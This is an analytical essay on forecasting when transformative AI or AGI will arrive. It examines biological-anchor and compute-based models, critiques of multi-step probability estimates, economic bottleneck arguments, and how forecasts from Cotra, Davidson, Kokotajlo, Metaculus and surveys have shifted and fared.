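People also hesitate to assign probabilities as high as 98 or 99 percent to anything uncertain. This barely distorts a single estimate, but the errors compound over a long chain of steps. If ten steps each have a 99 percent chance of success, all ten will succeed about 90 percent of the time, but a forecaster who never goes above 90 percent will put the chance at about 35 percent. Someone can therefore make an event look unlikely by splitting it into more steps.

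Yudkowsky, in *the multiple stage fallacy*, named the pattern after a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, given him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2 percent. An Alignment Forum entry, also titled *multiple stage fallacy*, adds that Trump had passed four of the stages by late March. By Silver's numbers, Trump then had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent, and he won the nomination. Having passed four stages, Trump was evidently stronger than Silver had assumed, which should have raised his odds in the last two.

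*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, claims that the method systematically gives answers that are too low. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that Yudkowsky offered only two examples, one of which was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman had wanted the answer to be yes, so he can't have added stages to get a pessimistic answer. He thinks that listing the steps guards against the optimism that misled Kahneman's textbook team. Two failures don't show that the method is biased, and nobody seems to have collected enough such forecasts to find out.

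### What the critics said

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss these risks in the paper and believe they avoided them. Readers who debated it with Sanders online mostly disagreed.

One critic argued that if the first step produced human-like learning, it would nearly guarantee the second and make the next three much more likely. People learn most physical skills within ten years and can do research after about twenty. An AI system that learned equally well but ran ten times as fast could become a researcher in two years. Thousands of copies could also practise in parallel and share what they learned, then help design better chips and robots.

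Sanders answered that copies can practise Go in parallel because a computer can simulate the board perfectly and tell who won. Driving is different because simulations of roads are imperfect and real crashes are expensive, so companies have to send out fleets and pay people to supervise them. According to Sanders, learning is slow because companies must repeatedly put a system to work, collect data and retrain it. If AGI appeared in 2038, it would have only about four years before the deadline to learn everyone's job.

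He also denied that the paper had treated the steps as independent. Its 46 percent for chips and power, for example, assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and would otherwise have been much lower. This answers the charge, but the adjustments could still be too small. A critic pointed to a likely case in the 70 percent chance that war doesn't derail progress. That estimate rests largely on the danger that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips, but if the world has already expanded chip production enormously, much less of it may depend on Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate might rely too much on today's conditions. Raising it to 90 percent, however, only moves the total from 0.4 to 0.5 percent.

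The same critic objected that the paper lists events that could knock progress off course but none that could put it back. He suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligence that makes key discoveries, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. Giving each a 5 percent chance of putting progress back on course raises the total to about 14 percent. Sanders thought it very reasonable to include such events. But the 5 percent figures are invented, and nearly all of the 14 percent comes from them. With 1 percent each, the total is about 3 percent. It is also hard to see how a boom alone would put progress back on course if the algorithms, robots and chips were still missing.

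Another objection is that the paper uses some evidence more than once. It cites the slow progress of self-driving cars as a reason to doubt the algorithms, and again as a reason to doubt fast learning. It also says that computers were far too weak to match a brain. If any one of these three problems explains why the cars were late, the delay is much weaker evidence for the other two.

### The technical steps in late 2026

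Self-driving cars are now weaker evidence for the paper's argument. Waymo, a sister company of Google, sells rides without a human driver in several American cities, though only within areas it has prepared for and with remote staff who can advise when a car can't determine how to proceed. Waymo's record supports Sanders's view that learning to drive takes years on real roads, but not the idea that it can't be done.

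The algorithms have also improved since 2023, and much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on tasks that computers can set and check in parallel. In this respect, learning to write software looks more like learning to play Go than learning to drive. There is still little evidence about jobs where feedback takes months or a mistake can injure someone.

The cost of running AGI has the lowest probability in the chain, and it depends on how much computation a brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, while Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ was probably enough. We can use Epoch AI's figures for data centres to see what $25 an hour buys. A one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year. If its chips are like those at Colossus 2, it has the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s, which comes to some 60 cents per H100 per hour. So $25 pays for about 40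 of them, and at 40 percent of peak speed they perform

40 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

That is 16 times Carlsmith's figure, but 6,000 to 60,000 times too little by the paper's estimate. The calculation ignores training costs and profit margins, and chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, $25 will buy about 600 times as much computation by the start of 2043, which would still be 10 to 100 times too little by the paper's estimate. This step is therefore close to certain if Carlsmith's estimate is right, but requires software much more efficient than the brain if the paper's is.

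Driving offers a rough test of the two estimates. One critic estimated in 2023 that self-driving cars ran on about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If driving takes a tenth of what a brain can do, the paper's range implies that a car would need at least 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 100,000 times as much. Waymo's cars don't do everything that a human driver does, but it is hard to believe that this explains a factor of 100,000.

The brain estimate also largely determines whether there will be enough chips. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, a billion artificial workers would need the equivalent of 2.5 billion H100s, about 120 times what the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Even if the world's stock of computing power grew only as fast as chips improve, it would reach that level around 2038. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s each, the workers would need 100,000 times as much. These two steps therefore mostly succeed or fail together, because both depend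 on the brain estimate. Raising both probabilities to 90 percent lifts the paper's total from 0.4 to 4.4 percent, and also raising the probabilities for algorithms and learning to 80 percent lifts it to 12 percent.

The case for a higher number is weakest for robots. No company sells one that could take over most manual jobs, and Sanders has a good argument that better AI alone won't change this. Many people would operate robots remotely for very low wages, which would put a human mind in control of each robot, but hardly any firms hire them to do it. That suggests robot bodies are not yet good or cheap enough.

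### Can the economy keep up with AI?

Capable AI might exist for years without transforming much. Steam engines, electricity and computers changed the world, but trend growth in output per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year. In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang cite this record and want strong evidence before expecting AI to push growth higher.

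Their main reason is that the sectors which technology improves least come to dominate the economy, an effect that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. They imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings, and suggest that making writing 100 times as fast might only double its size. We can reproduce their number by assuming that half the workers write, half build, and people always want essays and buildings in the same proportion. If a share *s* of the work becomes *a* times as fast and workers can change jobs, total output grows by a factor of

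1 / (*s*/*a* + 1 − *s*).

With *s* at 0.5 and *a* at 100, this is 1.98. Almost everybody now works in construction, so speeding up writing further would add practically nothing. If AI speeds up 90 percent of the work instead of half, output grows 9-fold, and at 99 percent it grows 50-fold.

The result also depends on how willing people are to buy more of whatever has become cheap. If they always split their spending equally between essays and buildings, the same improvement in writing would increase the value of output tenfold (the square root of 100) rather than twofold. Ramani and Wang acknowledge that the exact numbers depend on demand, but there is some historical support for their argument. Televisions and food became much cheaper, while spending on healthcare and education, which are poor substitutes for them, took a growing share of income.

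Bottlenecks limit how large the economy can become, but not how quickly it gets there. A doubling spread over 30 years adds 2.3 percent a year to growth. The same doubling within 10 years adds 7.2 percent, which would break the growth record by a wide margin before it faded. But for growth to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep removing bottlenecks, including manual steps in research such as pipetting. One reply is that AI could first automate AI research and then solve everything else, but Ramani and Wang answer that many of the same obstacles apply to automating AI research.

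Adoption can also be slow even when the technology works. Trains that need little or no input from a driver have existed for decades, but the London Underground still employs drivers, who earn nearly twice the national median. Supporters of nuclear power promised in 1954 that electricity would become too cheap to meter, but nuclear power's share of the world's energy has been flat since the 1990s. Housing, energy, transport and healthcare make up over a third of the American economy, and all four are heavily regulated and involve complicated physical work. Ramani and Wang also think that much knowledge is tacit, meaning experts use it but have never written it down, so AI may have to learn it on the job.

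Forecasts of automation have often ignored such obstacles. Ramani and Wang report that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reviewed 31 predictions industry insiders had made about self-driving cars and found that all 27 whose dates had passed were wrong. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, yet American job postings for radiologists reached a record in 2021.

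Even so, their conclusion is less pessimistic than their title. They would count AI as transformative only if growth accelerated well beyond its historical rate, and they suggest that AI may instead resemble the steam engine. But the industrial revolution is one of the two benchmarks in Karnofsky's definition. AI could be transformative in his sense without ever pushing growth above the 3 percent record, if it changed the world as much as steam power and related inventions did, over a similar number of decades.

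### Growth over a longer history

The 3 percent ceiling is a base rate, and like Davidson's it depends on the reference class. Ramani and Wang use the period since growth took off, but they concede that growth was once much closer to zero. If output per person grew 0.1 percent a year before the industrial revolution, it doubled about every 700 years, compared with about every 35 years at 2 percent. An observer in 1700 who treated the fastest growth on record as a ceiling would have wrongly ruled out the growth that followed.

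David Roodman studied the longer record for Open Philanthropy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates of world output that go back to 10,000 BC. He fitted a model in which the economy can grow faster as it gets larger. Without its random shocks, the model is roughly

growth rate of *Y* = *s* × *Y*^*B*,

where *Y* is world output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is above zero, each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the one before. Suppose that *B* is 0.5 and the next doubling takes 23 years, as it would at 3 percent a year. The following one takes 16 years, the one after that 11.5, and output becomes infinite after about 80 years. Roodman's fitted model reached infinity even sooner, in 2047 on its median path. He didn't take that literally, but considered it a sign that steady growth is not a safe default.

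The equation implies that growth should have kept rising, but growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady for more than a century. A common explanation is that richer societies used to have more children, some of whom had new ideas, but birth rates now fall as incomes rise. AI could restore the link between wealth and new ideas, because a richer economy can build more chips and run more AI researchers on them. Growth could then speed up, but only if AI can do enough of the work to avoid the bottlenecks. The long record is a good reason not to treat 3 percent growth as a law, but it is little help in predicting when growth will exceed that rate.

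Ramani and Wang cite financial markets as evidence that transformative AI won't arrive soon. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer, or to kill them, they would see less reason to save, and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found in 2023 that inflation-adjusted rates were low even on loans of 30 and 50 years. Those rates reflect what investors believed at the time, and investors may have thought little about AI.

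### Adoption so far

Since then, companies have spent heavily on AI, but that doesn't show that they produce more with it. In software development, the code merged by Anthropic's engineers rose eightfold, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Ramani and Wang would expect a gap of this kind. If writing code is half of an engineer's job and becomes eight times as fast, the formula for essays and buildings gives a gain of 1.8 times. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two figures describe different workers and the survey relies on their own impressions.

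Adoption should also be easiest in software, because programmers like new tools, can test the results at once and rarely need a regulator's permission. Hospitals and builders have none of these advantages. But coding agents came into use only in 2025, and manufacturers took decades to redesign their factories around electricity, so the lack of a productivity boom so soon would be weak evidence that none is coming.

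## What dates do these arguments give, and how have such forecasts fared?

Slow adoption can delay the effects of AI by years, but most published dates are for the capability itself. To reach a date, forecasters usually compare the effective compute that AGI requires with how fast developers are approaching that amount. With the remaining distance *D* in orders of magnitude and a yearly growth factor of *g*, the earlier formula for the wait in years becomes

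T = *D* / log₁₀(*g*).

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts the distance in 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude. GPT-3 had taken roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, and the midpoint of Cotra's anchors was 3 × 10³⁴. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the rate forecasters expected, crossing that distance takes

12 / 0.556 ≈ 22 years,

which ends in 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, which is closer to what happened, it takes about 12 years and ends in 2032.

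The choice between these growth rates affects the date more than a large error in the requirement does. A thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by 5.4 years at the slower rate and 2.9 years at the faster one, while using the wrong growth rate moves it by ten years. The formula also gives only the date when somebody could afford the training run. Planning the run, carrying it out and fixing what goes wrong could easily add a year or two.

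### Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts

Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of about 2050 (Alexander uses 2053). Covering twelve orders of magnitude in thirty years takes average growth of 2.5-fold a year. Steady growth of 3.6-fold a year would have given 2042, so her median implies that growth slows in later decades.

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040. She gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her median moved earlier because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. Possible regulation and the enormous investment required were reasons to expect a later date.

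Her new figures imply that the chance per year peaks and then falls. They imply a 23 percent chance that transformative AI arrives in the four years after 2036 if it hasn't arrived by then, but only a 20 percent chance in the ten years after 2040 if it still hasn't arrived. A drop like that makes sense if spending can't keep growing, because developers would then reach new orders of magnitude of computing power more slowly, but it is steep for someone whose estimate of the computing power required spans many orders of magnitude.

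Davidson's 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy, added feedback effects. AI systems that do part of AI research speed up further progress, and investors spend more once they see the results. The model assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, without a new paradigm. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks. Davidson's central estimate was that going from 20 percent of tasks to all of them takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. According to Alexander, adding the feedback effects moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

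### Checking the growth rates

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's model with data that Epoch AI had since collected. As Alexander presents the comparison, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it had grown 10.7-fold. They came close on spending and chip prices, but left out the lengthening of training runs. The largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 3 times. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall. (Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold in Epoch AI's data, so the same number appears twice by coincidence.)

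Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's result for image recognition, a 1.7-fold improvement each year, and lowered it. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained, and that such a model might need progress on several problems at once. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast. If she had kept the 1.7-fold rate, twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 22.

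Her figure was far too low as an estimate for text prediction, but her reasons for caution about AGI still apply. The corrected rate is also uncertain. With Patel and Han's 1.6-fold estimate of algorithmic progress, effective compute would have grown 5.8-fold a year and closed the gap by 2036. With Ho's tenfold estimate, it would do so in 2028.

Alexander reports that Crox's corrections bring the model's date to 2030, and concludes that one badly wrong input, or at most two, spoiled the forecast. But Crox made another change that Alexander doesn't mention. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, systems that capable are already fairly close to full automation, so Crox lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. The model's date for automating the whole economy then moved as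 follows:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's date of around 2030 is the mean of scenarios with dates from 2026 to 2035. The lower requirement contributes at least as much to the change as the faster growth does, and it depends on the 2.5 percent figure, which Crox admits is hard to support with data.

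Fast growth also has to continue. We estimated earlier that the largest training runs had reached about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in terms of 2020 algorithms, which is 4.9 orders of magnitude below the midpoint of Cotra's anchors. They would reach that midpoint in 2031 if growth continues at 10.7-fold a year, but not until about 2037 if it drops to threefold now.

### A wrong input or a wrong method?

In February 2026, Alexander's retrospective started an argument about what the failure showed. He holds that Cotra's method was sound. Progress since 2020 came mostly from more compute, and researchers could measure the gains from better algorithms as a multiple of compute. Neither was obvious at the time. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that her elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and had mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

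Better treatment of uncertainty might have revealed the problem. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive by today's typical median date. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected that the model treated rates such as algorithmic progress as fixed numbers rather than ranges. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 was sure that twelve more orders of magnitude were needed, but gave a 20 percent chance to 10.7-fold annual growth and an 80 percent chance to 3.6-fold. The forecast chance of getting there by 2032 would have been 20 percent, rather than the zero that follows from assuming 3.6-fold growth alone.

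A critic on LessWrong replied that Yudkowsky had been right in 2021 to reject the method itself. Cotra's calculation is a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses in the hope that their errors partly cancel. That works when each guess is roughly right. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, the typical error in the product is

√5 × 0.30 ≈ 0.67 orders of magnitude,

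or a factor of a little under five. But one guess that is wrong by a factor of a million ruins the product, however good the others are. The critic thinks nobody in 2020 understood intelligence well enough to guess the requirement, so averaging several guesses only hid the problem. An anchor that consists almost entirely of worms' nervous activity should have made readers distrust whatever process had produced the rest.

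As we saw, removing the worms hardly moves the midpoint, so this complaint is about how far to trust the method rather than the date it gives. It is still serious, because we have been able to check only half of the method. We now know much better how fast effective compute has grown, but still not how much of it AGI needs. Alexander's evidence for the corrected model is that its date of 2030 matches current opinion, but that opinion could be wrong, and it rests partly on the same trends in compute.

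The critic's claim that Yudkowsky's forecast was much better than Cotra's has the same weakness. Most forecasters, including Cotra, have moved towards earlier dates, but forecasts of AGI haven't resolved yet.

Yudkowsky also argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so a model that follows only one route gives dates that are too late. Alexander gives this argument some credit. Suppose that current methods have a 50 percent chance of producing AGI by 2050 and that some new method independently has a 30 percent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65 percent. This argument doesn't require anyone to guess what the new method will be, but it does require an estimate of that method's chance of success.

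### Does run-time reasoning count as a new paradigm?

Reasoning models are the best candidate so far for the change in methods that Yudkowsky expected, and the critic thinks they qualify. He estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last. Much of GPT-5's improvement must therefore have come from something other than training compute.

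Alexander accepts that progress sped up around 2024, but considers the effect too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Two commenters' estimates support him, since both are far too small to explain an error of twenty years. By the critic's own numbers, if reasoning replaced a missing factor of ten, it was equivalent to about one year of growth at the recent rate. Another commenter put the gain at two years of progress and doubted that developers could repeat it, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

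Reasoning models also still depend on scale. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky had a bigger change in mind, comparable to the one that made it possible to build aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900. Cotra's formula leaves out run-time compute. We think this is an important gap, but not a reason to abandon the calculation.

### Combining several views of difficulty

Forecasters can weight several views of difficulty, as Cotra weighted her anchors, instead of choosing one estimate of the requirement. They should also leave some probability that current methods won't be enough at any affordable scale.

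Here is an invented example. At the end of 2026, a forecaster puts 40 percent on AGI needing three more orders of magnitude of effective compute, 35 percent on eight, and 25 percent on "never by this route". Effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030 and threefold after that. The first three orders of magnitude take three years, so there is a 40 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2029. By the end of 2030, developers have covered four, and the other four take

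4 / log₁₀(3) ≈ 8.4 years.

The chance therefore rises to 75 percent in 2039 and stays there. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Change to the example | 40% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| None | End of 2029 | 2039 |
| Growth slows after 2028 instead of 2030 | Early 2031 | Mid-2041 |
| Growth stays tenfold | End of 2029 | End of 2034 |
| The larger requirement is ten orders of magnitude | End of 2029 | Mid-2043 |

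The median in this example is 2039. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the eight-order view to the three-order view makes it 2029. Real distributions are smoother, so their medians don't jump like this, but two forecasters who nearly agree can still report quite different medians.

As in Davidson's estimate, the weights should change as evidence comes in. Suppose that, once we allow for some spread, the three-order view gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and the eight-order view gives it 2 percent. If 2030 then ends without AGI, we multiply each weight by the probability that view gave to this outcome:

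0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, 0.35 × 0.98 = 0.343, 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

Dividing by their sum gives new weights of 12, 51 and 37 percent. The same calculation applies to evidence of fast progress. Suppose that in 2027 an AI system reliably completes month-long projects, and that the chance of this was 60, 20 and 10 percent under the three views. The original weights then become 72, 21 and 7 percent.

The forecast puts a quarter of its probability on "never by this route", but AGI could still arrive by another route, so that quarter needs dates of its own. Davidson's central prior for calendar years gives a 2.6 percent chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026, and a quarter of that adds less than one percentage point to the total. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that researchers would soon find another method might put the chance at 30 percent, which would add 7.5 points.

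In the Forethought essay that compares AGI to a cloud, Ord suggests applying the same idea to experts' forecasts. When well-informed experts disagree for years, he argues, nobody should be confident that their own forecast is better than all the others, and a mixture of the experts' distributions is a reasonable starting point. The mixture is wide, as are the individual distributions. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI early, gives an 80 percent interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. Like the anchors, the experts could all be wrong in the same direction, because they read each other's work and rely on the same few datasets.

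### What forecasters say now

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, uses METR's time horizons rather than biological anchors to estimate how much effective compute a given ability requires. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, the group had again moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

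One can also extrapolate the time horizon directly. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that the horizon doubles every 170 days and found that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in about four years. At that rate, the horizon grows nearly 400-fold in four years, enough to go from about 26 minutes to a month of work (167 hours). If we start instead from the horizon of a little over one hour that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it reaches a month around mid-2029 at the same pace, or around mid-2028 if it doubles every four months.

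Forecasters using this method have to guess how long a task AI must be able to complete, instead of how much compute it needs. Redwood Research chose a horizon of one month because AI might then start to speed up AI research substantially, not because a system with that horizon would be AGI. Ord objects that even if the trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AGI.

Surveys and forecasting sites give later dates, and each uses its own definition. On Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts, the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years in 2020 to about five in 2025. In July 2026, its forecasters expected a weak form of AGI in August 2028 and the "first general AI system", which must also handle robotics, in October 2032.

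In the largest survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts ran in 2023, the median forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues report that the wording can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

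The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, was 2050. "Superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts considered 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, their probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

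The last column shows how many more orders of magnitude of effective compute each date would imply if growth followed the invented example. We calculated these figures to compare the dates as views of difficulty, but the forecasters may expect quite different growth.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Implied distance from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | 1.5 |
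| Kokotajlo | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 3.5 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 | 4.9 |
| Ord | Could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | 7.6 |
| Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | 10.9 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 11.9 |
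| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Outperforms nine in ten professionals in non-physical occupations, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 13.3 |

The distances in the last two rows are hard to believe as estimates of compute. Adding twelve or thirteen orders of magnitude to today's largest runs gives more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's evolution anchor, which estimates the computation done by all the animals in our evolutionary past. Respondents probably didn't mean that AGI needs more than that. They may expect growth to slow far more than the example assumes. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year after 2030, a date of 2047 would imply only about seven orders of magnitude. Or they may think that AGI needs ideas that more compute won't provide, in which case the formula doesn't describe their view.

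Ord allows for both possibilities in his median of 2038. He expects growth in compute to slow as spending and chip production reach their limits. He also points out that the recent leaps came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt, which isn't possible in most other work. If scaling hasn't produced very powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, he would take that as a sign that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough and, in terms of our example, shift weight to "never by this route".

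Kokotajlo's view differs most in how little he thinks is missing. Once AI can do all of a laboratory's programming, he expects AI systems to speed up the remaining research enough to reach superintelligence about a year later. His colleague Eli Lifland expects this to take about two years, and in early 2026 he forecast that coding itself would be automated in the early 2030s. They built their model together, so different data can't explain their disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find more widely that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same evidence, often reach very different conclusions.

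### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts based on computing power go back to the 1980s, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists the best known. In 1988 Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted AGI in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same method and each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Moravec's first forecast failed, but Kurzweil's and Legg's still look possible.

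A list of failed predictions makes forecasters look too optimistic, because until AGI exists, a prediction can fail only by being too early. Someone who said in 1990 that AGI would take 300 years may be just as wrong as Moravec was, but we can't know yet. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, since it leaves no way to tell whose probabilities to trust.

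Forecasts of shorter-term progress have erred in both directions. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. At that pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The 65 percent figure weights each category of prediction equally. Weighting each of the fifteen predictions equally gives 75 percent, but nearly half of them were about compute.

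Cotra's recent record is mixed too. Her predictions for 2025, made in December 2024, were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. In January 2026 she made predictions for the rest of that year. Within a few months, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering predictions already looked much too conservative.

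Such errors are small compared with the disagreement over AGI, but they move the headline dates considerably. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder shifted by more than a year in one quarter. Lifland's median for a broader milestone moved from 2032 to 2031 and then to 2033 between December 2024 and July 2025, the last time because he corrected his own model. These revisions are small next to an interval that covers decades. Ord thinks reporting only the median hides the width of that interval, because most people hear "2030" as a promise for about that year.

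Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is the next prominent one to fall due. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of meeting the early-2027 date at around 6 percent. If the date passes without such a system, anyone who shared that estimate should multiply the probability of each later date by only about 1.06, while someone who had given Anthropic's forecast a 50 percent chance should double it.
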